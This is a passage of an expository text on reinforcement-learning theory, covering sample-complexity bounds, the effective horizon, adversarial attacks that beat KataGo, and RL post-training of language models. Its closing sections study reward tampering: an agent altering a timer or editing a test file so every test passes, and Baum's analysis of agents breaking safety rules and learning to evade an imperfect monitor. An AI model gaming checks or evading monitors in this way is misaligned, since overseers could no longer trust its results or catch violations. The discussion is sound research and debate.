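With 20 levels, 10 actions and ε = 0.001, that is about 10 billion times log K.

In the second version, Tirinzoni and colleagues add a larger reward κ, at least twice ε, to one action at a leaf on the right. The lower bound is now at most about

(12SA/κ) × log K.

For κ = 1, this is about 126 million times log K. If ε shrinks to a millionth, the first bound becomes a thousand times larger, but the second doesn't change. Both trees have the same smallest action gap, ε, so the smallest gap alone doesn't determine how hard an environment is to learn.

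The second tree is easier because the agent can ignore the left half once it has estimated every reward to within κ/2. By then it knows that the best reward on the right is larger than any on the left. An optimal policy doesn't go left, so the agent never has to find out which action there gives a reward of ε. In the first tree, the tiny reward is the only one, so the agent has to check every leaf for it.

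Adding up the inverses of the action gaps, as in a slot-machine problem, would give the wrong answer for both trees. In the first, most leaves contain only worthless actions, so no action there has a gap. The agent's loss comes from going to one of these leaves instead of the good one. Tirinzoni and colleagues get the right answer by requiring every visit to a leaf to be part of a path through the tree. Without this requirement, the first bound would be about 56,000 times log K instead of 10 billion.

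They also proved that a standard optimistic algorithm, UCBVI, has regret of order H⁴SA log K divided by the smallest nonzero policy gap. In the second tree that gap is at least κ/2, so an agent that doesn't know the layout can still achieve the easier rate, apart from the powers of H.

These results describe the very long run. Regret in the first tree can't exceed ε per episode, so with ε = 0.001 the bound can't hold until after about 350 trillion episodes. Both bounds are still proportional to S. Large gaps reduce the number of times an agent has to try each action, but they don't explain how it can learn without visiting most states.

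### The effective horizon

The lock with a reward for each correct action suggests why some very large environments are easy to learn. An agent that acts at random after its first choice still earns at least 1 if that choice was right, and earns nothing if it was wrong. It can therefore recognize a good action before it has learned to act well afterwards.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, turned this idea into a measure of difficulty. They started with a simple algorithm for environments without randomness, called Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP. For each step of the episode in turn, GORP does the following:

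- It replays the actions it has already settled on.
- It tries every possible sequence of the next k actions, m times each, and acts at random for the rest of the episode.
- It finds the sequence with the highest average reward and settles on the first action of that sequence.

With k = 1, this means choosing the action that is best if all later actions are random. A larger k adds a search over the next few steps. The number of steps GORP takes is H²Aᵏm, because it does this H times, for Aᵏ sequences, with m episodes of H steps for each. We can write this as H²Aʰ, where

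h = k + log_A(m).

The effective horizon is the smallest h for which GORP has at least a 50% chance of finding an optimal policy. A general algorithm for such environments may need about HA^H/2 steps in the worst case, so learning is much easier when h is much smaller than H.

In the lock that rewards each correct action, k = 1 and m = 1 are enough, so the effective horizon is 1. It is still 1 if the lock instead gives the sum of these rewards at the end, because GORP uses only the total reward. If the lock rewards only a completely correct sequence, the effective horizon is about 20, the same as the actual horizon.

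### Tests on 155 environments

To find out whether real tasks are more like the easy lock or the hard one, Laidlaw and colleagues collected 155 environments without randomness from common benchmarks. These were 67 short versions of Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen games and 33 MiniGrid puzzles. The horizons ranged from 10 to 200 steps, and the number of states from tens to tens of millions.

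For each environment, they wrote down the complete MDP as a table. Their program put the simulator into a state, took an action it hadn't tried there, recorded the reward and the next state, and repeated this until no untried actions were left. It then merged duplicate states. The researchers left out environments with more than 100 million states. From the complete table, they could calculate the exact values of optimal play and random play by working backwards, as in the factory example.

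In 104 of the 155 environments, it was optimal simply to choose the action with the highest value under random play. PPO, a popular deep reinforcement learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104 environments (77%), but in only 15 of the other 51 (29%).

The table compares the effective horizon with older bounds. The correlation measures how well each bound ranks the environments by the number of steps PPO needed. The typical error is the median factor by which the bound differs from that number. The last two columns give the percentage of environments for which the bound correctly predicts whether each of two algorithms, PPO and DQN, will succeed. The covering length is the number of random episodes needed for an even chance of trying every action in every state. The planning window is the number of steps ahead whose rewards the agent must consider.

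| Bound | Correlation (PPO) | Typical error (PPO) | Success predicted (PPO) | Success predicted (DQN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, HA^H/2 | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% | 76% |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 72% | 85% |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% | 85% |
| Number of states, SAH | 0.26 | 20 | 67% | 77% |
| Effective horizon, H²Aʰ | 0.81 | 31 | 86% | 86% |

The effective horizon is clearly the best predictor for PPO. For DQN, it is only one percentage point more accurate at predicting success, although it also ranks the environments better than the other bounds do. Always predicting success would be right 61% of the time for PPO and 75% for DQN. The bounds' accuracies are somewhat too high, because each bound used the cut-off that worked best on these same environments.

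For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon gives a much closer estimate of learning time than the worst-case bound. The worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ training steps, but PPO and DQN both needed fewer than 1.5 million. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, which with three actions gives about 180 million steps, still over 100 times more than either algorithm needed.

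Laidlaw and colleagues also tested whether the measure predicts the effect of extra rewards for progress, such as opening a door. Across 77 modified puzzles, the correlation between the predicted and actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. Predictions based on the planning window had a lower correlation for PPO, at 0.20, but a higher one for DQN, at 0.70.

### Environments with randomness

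GORP learns a fixed sequence of actions, which is of little use if the same actions can lead to different states. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) replaces GORP's averages with predictions. Its algorithm, SQIRL, collects episodes of random play and trains a neural network to predict the total reward that follows each action in each state. If k is greater than 1, SQIRL refines the predictions by looking k − 1 steps further ahead. It then fixes its policy for the current step and moves on to the next.

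The number of steps SQIRL needs is exponential only in a version of the effective horizon. It also grows with a measure of how many examples the network needs to predict well on similar data. If a table replaces the network, the factor of S comes back. The theorem therefore relies on neural networks' ability to generalize, which people have observed in practice but can't yet fully explain.

To test SQIRL, Laidlaw and colleagues added randomness to the 155 environments by giving each step a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of them, always choosing the action that would be best if all later actions were random still earned at least 95% of the optimal reward (measured from the lowest possible reward). PPO solved 96 environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed. This suggests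 that the deep learning algorithms succeed for reasons similar to SQIRL's, although they also solved some environments that SQIRL didn't.

### Go

Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game by playing against itself, and its strongest version trained on 29 million games. At about 200 moves per game, those games contained at most six billion positions. AlphaGo Zero also searched ahead before each move, but even 10,000 extra positions per move would bring the total to only about 6 × 10¹³.

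Suppose a win in Go is worth 1 and we want a policy whose win rate is within 10 percentage points of optimal. With 361 possible moves, the weakest of the tabular lower bounds, SA/ε², is about 4 × 10¹⁷⁴ games, ignoring constants and the conditions on the shape of the tree. AlphaGo Zero used fewer than 10⁸ games.

The theorem doesn't apply to AlphaGo Zero, which had to succeed only at Go and knew the rules. In Go, similar positions often call for similar moves, and a neural network can use this similarity. Also, nobody has shown that AlphaGo Zero came within 10 percentage points of optimal play against every opponent.

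### Superhuman play that isn't optimal

Later experiments showed that even stronger programs play far from optimally against some opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained an adversary program only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

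The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Its main method was to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then fail to detect that it was about to be captured. Human experts can learn to use the same method. Yet the adversary generally plays badly and loses to amateurs.

Against a fixed opponent, Go is an ordinary MDP in which the opponent's replies are part of the environment. Amateurs can beat the adversary, so some policy usually wins against it, and KataGo falls short of that policy by most of the available reward. KataGo learned mainly by playing itself, and the positions the adversary creates rarely came up in those games.

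Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, but a new one beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games. After the developer added positions from new attacks too, another adversary won 56% against the May 2024 version, which examined 65,536 positions per move.
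- The researchers trained a defender and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. A fresh adversary then beat the final defender in 81% of games, using less than 5% as much computing power as the defender's training. When the defender searched eight times as many positions per move, that adversary won only 4%, but the attacker from the last round still won 42% against a much deeper search.
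- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. An adversary won 78% of games against it.

Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any one known attack, but the defenses didn't work against new versions of the attack, even when a person would hardly notice the difference.

In August 2026 the Go champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can still beat the best programs with deliberately chaotic moves, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He was making a remark, not reporting a test. 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that a month earlier the top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo had beaten KataGo two games to one. But Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Even a perfect player might lose after giving Shin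 that head start, so the result alone doesn't show that KataGo played suboptimally.

Optimal play is hard to identify even on a 9 by 9 Go board. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most of the openings KataGo had judged to be draws were still rated as draws after further analysis, but that its assessment of some variations had changed a lot since 2024.

### Predicting success in advance

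Instance-dependent measures mostly explain success after the fact. To calculate the effective horizon exactly, Laidlaw and colleagues needed the complete table of an environment, which is enough to compute an optimal policy without learning. For SQIRL, they chose k and m for each environment by trying many values and checking the results against the known optimum.

An agent can't reliably find out from its own experience that its environment is easy. Suppose the lock that gives a reward of 1 for each correct action, for a total of 20, also has one other sequence that starts with a different action and gives a reward of 1,000 at the end. Under random play, this reward adds less than a hundred-millionth to the value of that sequence's first action. After 80 episodes, GORP with k = 1 would still almost certainly settle on the sequence with a total reward of 20, having seen no sign of the larger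 reward. But adding the larger reward would have raised the effective horizon from 1 to almost 20.

With a known upper limit on the reward, it would be possible to check whether the agent had finished searching. If no sequence can yield more than 20, an agent that earns 20 is optimal. But the limit couldn't be used to predict how many episodes the search would take.

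## Reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, which is called pretraining. Many then train it further with reinforcement learning, often on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. The reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

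### Text generation as a Markov decision process

The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, an action is the next token, and the next state is that text with the token added. The transitions are deterministic and known, so the agent only has to learn which texts earn a reward.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (A = 10⁵) and answers of 1,000 tokens (H = 1,000), each prompt has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers. Two different texts never lead to the same state, so the states form a tree, as in the lock in which wrong actions have no visible effect. If only one answer is right, an agent that treats every text separately needs about 5 × 10⁴⁹⁹⁹ tries on average to find it. Real questions have many acceptable answers, but even if only ten of the tokens had to be exactly right and the other 990 could be anything, a random answer would succeed only once in 10⁵⁰ tries.

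A pretrained model gives some tokens higher probability than others. Suppose again that there is only one right answer, 1,000 tokens long, and that the model gives each correct token a probability of 99.3% when the text so far is correct. It then writes the whole answer with probability 0.993¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 1,100. If the probability per token is 97.3%, this falls to about 1 in 770 billion.

In general, if the model succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

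1 − (1−p)ᵏ.

If each try succeeds with probability p = 1/1,000, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 1,000 tries and 95% after 3,000. If p = 10⁻¹², the chance after 1,000 tries is one in a billion, and it takes about 690 billion tries to reach 50%.

Training depends on these successes. GRPO, a popular algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, if every answer in the group fails, every reward equals the average and the agent learns nothing from that prompt. With eight answers per group, about one group in 125 contains at least one success when p = 1/1,000, and about one in 125 billion does when p = 10⁻¹².

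### Which costs are data and which are computation

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out how the cost of learning depends on the pretrained model, also called the base model. They treat a whole answer as a single action, and the learner has to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ base).

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the base model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best policy for this objective, π*, multiplies the base model's probability for each answer y by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which this raises the probability of any answer to any prompt x:

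C = max over x and y of π*(y | x) / base(y | x).

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and β = 0.1, so that e^(1/β) is about 22,000. If the base model answers correctly with probability 1/1,000, π* does so about 96% of the time, and C is about 960. If the base model's probability is 10⁻¹², π* answers correctly only about twice in 100 million tries. The penalty therefore limits how far even the optimal policy can move from the base model.

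The theory measures data use and computation separately. Data use is the number of answers for which the learner looks up the reward, which may require a human judge or a slow program. Computation is the number of answers the learner samples from a model, and it can look up rewards only for answers it has sampled. Foster and colleagues also assume that d numerical features describe each answer, and that the optimal policy reweights the base model's probabilities according to a weighted sum of these features. This is similar to training only the last layer of a neural network.

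Under these assumptions, the amount of data need not depend on coverage. An earlier algorithm, XPO, searches for informative answers and needs only about d²/ε² rewards, however poor the base model is. A learner that simply samples from its current policy needs on the order of C rewards in the worst case.

Computation does depend on coverage. Foster and colleagues proved that when rewards differ by at most 1, a learner must either look up the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible answers or, in the worst case, draw a number of samples of order

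min( C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2) ).

For β = 0.05 and 8,000 features, the second and third quantities are both about 22,000. In the hard environment, a single hidden answer earns a high reward. The learner can find it by sampling from the base model, which takes about C samples, or by searching for the right feature weights, which takes a number of samples exponential in d. The bound holds even if the learner can sample from every policy in its class. It doesn't cover learning from a person or a stronger model that supplies the answer.

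The SpannerSampling algorithm draws many pairs of answers from the base model. It looks up rewards only for pairs whose features differ in a way it hasn't yet tested. With d features, it soon runs out of such pairs, so it can draw more samples without looking up more rewards. It then estimates the feature weights, samples again from the base model, and filters the samples to favor answers with high predicted rewards. It uses the rewards of the remaining answers to improve the estimate.

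When rewards are at most 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm looks up about

n = d² / (β × min(ε, β))

rewards and draws about Cn²/β² samples. For d = 1,000 and β = ε = 0.1, that is 100 million rewards and C × 10¹⁸ samples. These numbers are far too high to be practical, but they show that computation can grow in proportion to C while the amount of data doesn't depend on it. The final policy also has to draw and filter about C samples for each answer it gives.

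The learner can avoid most of this computation if it can explore from partly written answers and π* has a suitable token-by-token form. The computation it needs then depends on the largest factor by which π* raises the probability of any single token. For example, if π* doubles the probability of every token in a correct 1,000-token answer, that factor is 2, while the factor for the whole answer is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

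### How pretraining produces coverage

Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(probability) for the text in the training data. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Coverage Principle* that this average can be a poor guide to how well the model will do when it has many tries. They replace the worst-case coefficient C with a coverage profile,

Cov_N = P[ target(y | x) / model(y | x) ≥ N ],

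where the answer y comes from a target policy that gives good answers. This is the proportion of the target's answers that the model is at least N times less likely to give. A small Cov_N is both necessary and sufficient for success with a method called Best-of-N, which samples about N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

For example, suppose each question has one right answer. Model A gives every right answer a probability of 1/1,000. Model B gives 90% of them a probability of ½ and the rest a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰. Model A has the lower cross-entropy, 6.9 against 10.6. But with 100 tries per question, A solves about 10% of the questions and B solves 90%. With 10,000 tries, A solves nearly all of them and B still solves 90%.

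The cross-entropy of a whole answer also tends to grow with its length. A guarantee based only on the divergence between the target and the model requires about e^(KL/ε) tries, which is 10⁴³ for a divergence of 10 and ε = 0.1. In experiments with a graph problem, Chen and colleagues found that the divergence grew in proportion to the length of the answer but coverage did not get worse. They proved that next-token prediction can reach good coverage with less data than it needs for a low cross-entropy. This requires the training text to contain good answers with reasonable probability. The theorem does not imply coverage of a task that has no counterpart in the training text.

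### Rewards that come only at the end

A reward for the final answer doesn't show which tokens caused success or failure. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, calculated how much harder this can make learning. In their model, each prompt has exactly one correct answer. A fixed but unknown weighting of known features scores each correct token above every alternative by a margin of at least m.

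For prompts where the base model gives the correct answer with probability at least α, a simple learning algorithm reduces the error rate to ε with about

(1/α + 1/ε) / m²

reward lookups, ignoring logarithms. When α is no better than chance, 1/α is Aᴴ, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ in the running example. Prompts like these limit how far the average error over all prompts can fall, a limit that Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call the base model barrier. A base model trained on n examples already has an error of about 1/(m²n), and reducing it much further with final-answer rewards can take exponentially many lookups. They proved matching lower bounds, so a better reinforcement learning algorithm would not remove the barrier.

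Rewards for partial answers remove the exponential term in this model. If a checker rewards each token that keeps the text correct, Aᴴ falls to HA, which is only 10⁸. The learner can find the first token by trying at most 100,000 possibilities, then move on to the second, as in the lock that gives a reward for each correct action. Such a checker is a strong assumption for real mathematics, where many different first sentences can begin a correct proof.

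Final rewards are not always so costly. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm that learns from them with about

coverability × H³ / ε²

episodes, multiplied by a measure of the size of the function class and ignoring logarithms. They assume a total reward of at most 1 and the "completeness" condition that Steier considers hard to check. Coverability is low if a single distribution over states and actions gives reasonable probability to everything that the policies in the learner's class might do. If the class contains every policy for writing text, coverability is again Aᴴ, so the guarantee is useful only for a much narrower class.

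The same paper describes a two-step environment with known transitions where learning from final rewards alone requires a number of samples exponential in d, the number of features. With a reward at each step, about d²/ε² samples are enough. So how much harder it is to learn from final rewards doesn't depend only on the number of steps.

### How training can lose coverage

A good starting model does not guarantee fast learning, because the agent samples from its current policy, and training can make the best answers rarer. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure coverage by the average number of samples needed to get an optimal answer. They construct a problem with a single prompt in which the base model needs at most six samples on average.

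REINFORCE, the basic method behind GRPO and PPO, was run on this problem with exact gradients, so the agent had no sampling noise. Its average reward rose steadily, but the number of samples needed for an optimal answer grew to e^(c/√ε), where c is roughly constant. For ε = 0.0001, this is e^(100c). Learning took at least about that many steps.

One reason this can happen is that the update to an answer's score is proportional to the answer's current probability. Suppose the best answer has reward 1 and probability 1/6, a fairly good one has reward 0.9 and probability 1/2, and the rest have reward 0. The average reward is about 0.62. The best answer's score rises in proportion to 1/6 × 0.38 ≈ 0.06, and the fairly good answer's in proportion to 1/2 × 0.28 ≈ 0.14. The agent therefore learns to prefer the more common answer even though it is worse.

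A penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't solve the problem, because it has to be weak for the agent to improve much. Huang and colleagues instead strongly penalize moving away from a recent version of the policy, and regularly update that version. The agent takes many small steps, each easy to learn. They proved that, for a simplified class of models, the total numbers of samples and steps depend on the base model's coverage, without the exponential growth.

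### Does training add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the proportion of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The trained models were better at k = 1, but their starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

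This pattern can arise when training makes most problems easier but a few much harder. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems with probability 2%, so its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99%. If training raises the probability to 90% on 80 problems and lowers it to 0.01% on the other 20, pass@1 rises to 72% but pass@256 falls to about 80%.

Lucky guesses could also inflate pass@k in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. On 24 of them, at least one correct answer came from valid reasoning. They concluded that current reinforcement learning methods make a model use its existing abilities more efficiently but don't add new ones. Training a model on solutions written by a stronger model, however, raised pass@k at every k they tested.

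Other researchers have found a similar pattern. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a small model solved after training, though its most likely answer had been wrong before. The base model could already solve all 29 within 64 tries. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed the probabilities of a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

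However, a model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems while they trained a model with 7 billion parameters. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more became unsolvable. Some of this change may be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem with probability p = 1/1,000 on each attempt fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time.

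Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to training on problems the model can already sometimes solve. If the model solves a problem once in eight tries, its success rate p is probably around 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied. On two harder benchmarks, extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

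They therefore designed BBG, a method that trains mostly on problems with no success in eight tries. BBG scores a wrong answer as −1 and doesn't subtract the group's average, so the model can still learn from a group of failures by making those wrong answers less likely. The table gives pass@256 on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Base model | REINFORCE | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
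| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

BBG mostly prevents the losses. Its only large gain over the base model is on AIME 2025. That benchmark has 30 problems, so ten percentage points equals three problems.

The evidence that reinforcement learning produces new abilities is stronger when training is longer or designed differently. *BroRL* (2025) cites the earlier ProRL project as showing that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model solves, and proposes sampling more answers per prompt as another way to scale up training. In the 2026 paper on the 29 grade-school problems, most of the early improvement came from formatting answers correctly, but another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41% even when answers were graded leniently on format.

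The clearest counterexample to the pattern found by Yue and colleagues comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of programs. With 256 tries per problem, the trained model solved 96.3% of about 300 problems, compared with 85.7% for its starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. Even with eight tries, the trained model solved 88.2%, more than the starting model solved with 256. Its lead narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 tries to 10.6 at 256, partly because it had few problems left to solve.

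The model's earlier training may explain some of the disagreement. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning raises pass@1 but not pass@k at larger k if the model has already been trained on written solutions to the same questions. Applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. But 32 tries may be too few to reveal the crossover that Yue and colleagues saw in other models.

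Training on a few solutions from a teacher can also help a model solve new problems. Cai and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems that a model could barely solve or just failed to solve in 256 tries, and trained it on a teacher's solutions to them. They then continued with ordinary GRPO. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5 points. This result is consistent with the lower bound on computation, because the teacher supplied solutions that the model would have needed very many samples to find.

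### How far training can move a model

The difference between a new ability and a more reliable old one is partly a matter of degree. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can build new abilities by combining simpler ones the model already has. Suppose a problem has 40 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹², so training directly on it is hopeless. If practicing on shorter problems raises the model's success rate on each step to 98%, it solves the long problem 45% of the time. For any realistic k of 10 or more, its pass@k on that problem rises from almost zero to almost 100%, even though it could already do each step half the time.

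We can measure how far such training has to move the model. If the base model answers correctly with probability p, the closest policy that always answers correctly has a divergence of log(1/p) from it. That is 6.9 for p = 1/1,000 and 27.6 for p = 10⁻¹². Finding a first success takes about 1/p samples, which is the exponential of this distance. With a billion samples and no other help, an agent can expect to find answers within a distance of about 21, but hardly any at 27.6. Partial rewards, easier problems and a teacher's solutions let the agent cover a long distance in shorter steps, and each improved model can serve as the starting point for the next round.

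A language model can still be optimal on a particular prompt if it always gives a correct answer and correct answers receive the maximum reward of 1. When the reward has no known maximum, for example when faster programs get higher rewards, the model faces the same problem as the agent in the lock with a hidden reward of 1,000. It can learn to write programs that are very fast compared with those it is likely to sample, but a much faster one may exist that it would write only once in 10¹⁰⁰ tries.

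## What the bounds imply about whether trained agents pursue reward

A language model that earns more reward for faster programs could write a faster program, or it could alter the timer. Altering the timer is a form of reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that gives it reward instead of doing the task. One simple argument is that trained agents will tamper when they get the chance, because an optimal agent would, and another is that they won't, because trained agents can't be optimal.

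### The argument from optimality

The first argument has three premises:

1. Reinforcement learning converges to an optimal policy for the reward the agent receives.
2. If taking control of the reward pays more than anything else the agent could do, an optimal policy takes control.
3. Trained agents will sometimes be in that position.

If all three are true, trained agents will sometimes take control of their reward. Premise 2 follows from the definition of an optimal policy, as long as "reward" means the number that the training algorithm receives. A designer may want that number to measure speed, but the algorithm treats a reading from an altered timer like any other. Premise 3 depends on what the agent can affect. A Go program whose only actions are legal moves can't change how the game is scored.

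The lower bounds weaken premise 1. In the tree with 1.1 million states, an algorithm that reliably finds a policy within 1 of optimal needs at least about 170 billion episodes, and many real tasks have far more states.

However, the bounds weaken the premise only in the worst case, and nobody may train agents in such an environment. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of the 155 benchmark environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, so premise 1 was true in those 95. An agent can also fall short of optimal for reasons unrelated to tampering, as in the tree, where an agent that misses the better combination loses 2 out of 32.

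Tampering may even be easier to learn than the task. If an agent can edit the test file that grades its program, one command may make every test pass, while a correct program may take hundreds of lines. A scoring bug that takes 300 exact moves in a row to trigger is much harder to learn to exploit. A bound in terms of S, A and H is the same in both cases.

Some arguments of this kind don't require convergence. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose reward when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. Suppose an agent completes its mission 60% of the time if it follows the safety rules and 90% if it breaks them. A completed mission earns 1, a detected violation loses 2, and the monitor detects a violation with probability q. Breaking the rules then earns 0.9 − 2q on average,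 which is more than the 0.6 earned by following them whenever q is below 15%.

Any algorithm that makes better-rewarded behavior more likely will push the agent towards breaking the rules in this example, provided the agent sometimes breaks them during training. Baum adds that more training can make the agent better at evading the monitor, which lowers q and further raises the expected reward for violations. This argument is about the direction in which training pushes an agent, and it doesn't establish how far training will push it or what the agent will do in situations unlike its training.

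### Turner's objection

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputed the first argument in an influential 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses the reward when it can either get the reward or complete the task, but not both. His main claim is that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such agents.

In one of Turner's examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, such as recognizing trash and picking it up. If the robot wasn't thinking about the button, the press doesn't strengthen any thoughts about it. The robot may later work out what the button does, but by then it already makes decisions based on trash. It also has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons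 instead of collecting trash.

Turner also discusses the theorems behind premise 1. Suppose a drug on the other side of the world would give a person an enormous reward. An algorithm that computes optimal values will eventually pass that value back, step by step, to the person's current state, and the person will set off to get the drug. But convergence theorems assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every state. Turner replies that a real agent that tried every action even once would soon kill itself, so capable agents won't explore this way. They therefore needn't try tampering either, and the theorems don't apply to them.

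The essay's objection rests on the actions an agent never tries rather than on sample complexity, so it would apply even to an agent with unlimited data, as long as the data left out some actions. The closest formal result is Cohen, Catt and Hutter's theorem that agents which explore everything eventually fall into traps.

In a discussion of the essay, Turner came closer to sample complexity, remarking that a language model in training will never try every possible sequence of tokens, so even finite-time guarantees won't take effect in practice. This is still a weaker claim than a lower bound, which would rule out a better guarantee for any algorithm rather than show that a particular guarantee doesn't help.

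Turner argues that training selects for everything that accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for reward itself. This is a reply to the common objection that we should expect agents to seek reward because training selects them for getting it. If the goal in every training level is the only red object, for example, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their main aim.

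Critics pointed out that agents trained on a game's score usually keep scoring well from new starting positions, so these agents may pursue the score, or something very close to it, in most situations. Turner agreed that trained agents would tend to earn more reward than untrained ones, but didn't think this settled what they would do when earning reward and doing the task require different actions. Turner roughly estimated a 2–5% chance that agents would base their decisions mainly on something tightly correlated with reward, and about a 60% chance that they would care about reward at least somewhat for its own sake.

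The essay covers only algorithms such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly instead of planning with a model of the environment. Turner accepts that AIXI, which plans explicitly to maximize reward, would take control of its reward signal.

Turner's essay asked why an agent early in training would think "if putting trash away leads to reward, then put it away", any more than it would think the same about making a wall look blue. Turner qualified this argument in a 2025 note, writing that the essay had missed how pretraining on text could make thoughts about reward available early in reinforcement learning. Training with human feedback may well reinforce those thoughts, and Turner now considers the question empirical.

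Pretraining affects which behaviors reinforcement learning is likely to find. If a pretrained model already considers what its grader will check when writing one answer out of 1,000, training can find such answers and strengthen them when they earn more reward than average. At a rate of one in a trillion, training would almost certainly never find one.

### Why an agent that isn't optimal can still pursue reward

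The second argument starts from the lower bounds:

1. In a large environment, no algorithm can find a near-optimal policy from a realistic amount of data.
2. So agents trained in large environments are not near-optimal.
3. An agent that isn't near-optimal doesn't pursue reward.

The conclusion would be that agents trained in large environments don't pursue reward. Premise 1 wrongly extends a worst-case result to every large environment. But even if premises 1 and 2 were true, the argument would fail because premise 3 is false. Whether an agent pursues reward depends on how it chooses its actions, not on how much reward those actions earn, which is what optimality measures.

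Two agents on the three-step factory machine illustrate the difference. The first calculates which policy should earn the most reward, but it believes the fast setting breaks the machine 10% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. It therefore leaves the dial on fast and earns 2.25 on average. The second has the sequence "slow, slow, fast" stored in a table, makes no calculations and earns the optimal 2.6.

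Now suppose the owner lowers the reward for the fast setting from 1 to 0.5 and gives both agents the new figures. The first agent switches to the slow setting throughout and earns 2.4, while the second behaves as before and earns 2.1. This shows that the first agent was pursuing reward all along, although it was 0.35 short of the optimum, and that the second was optimal without taking reward into account.

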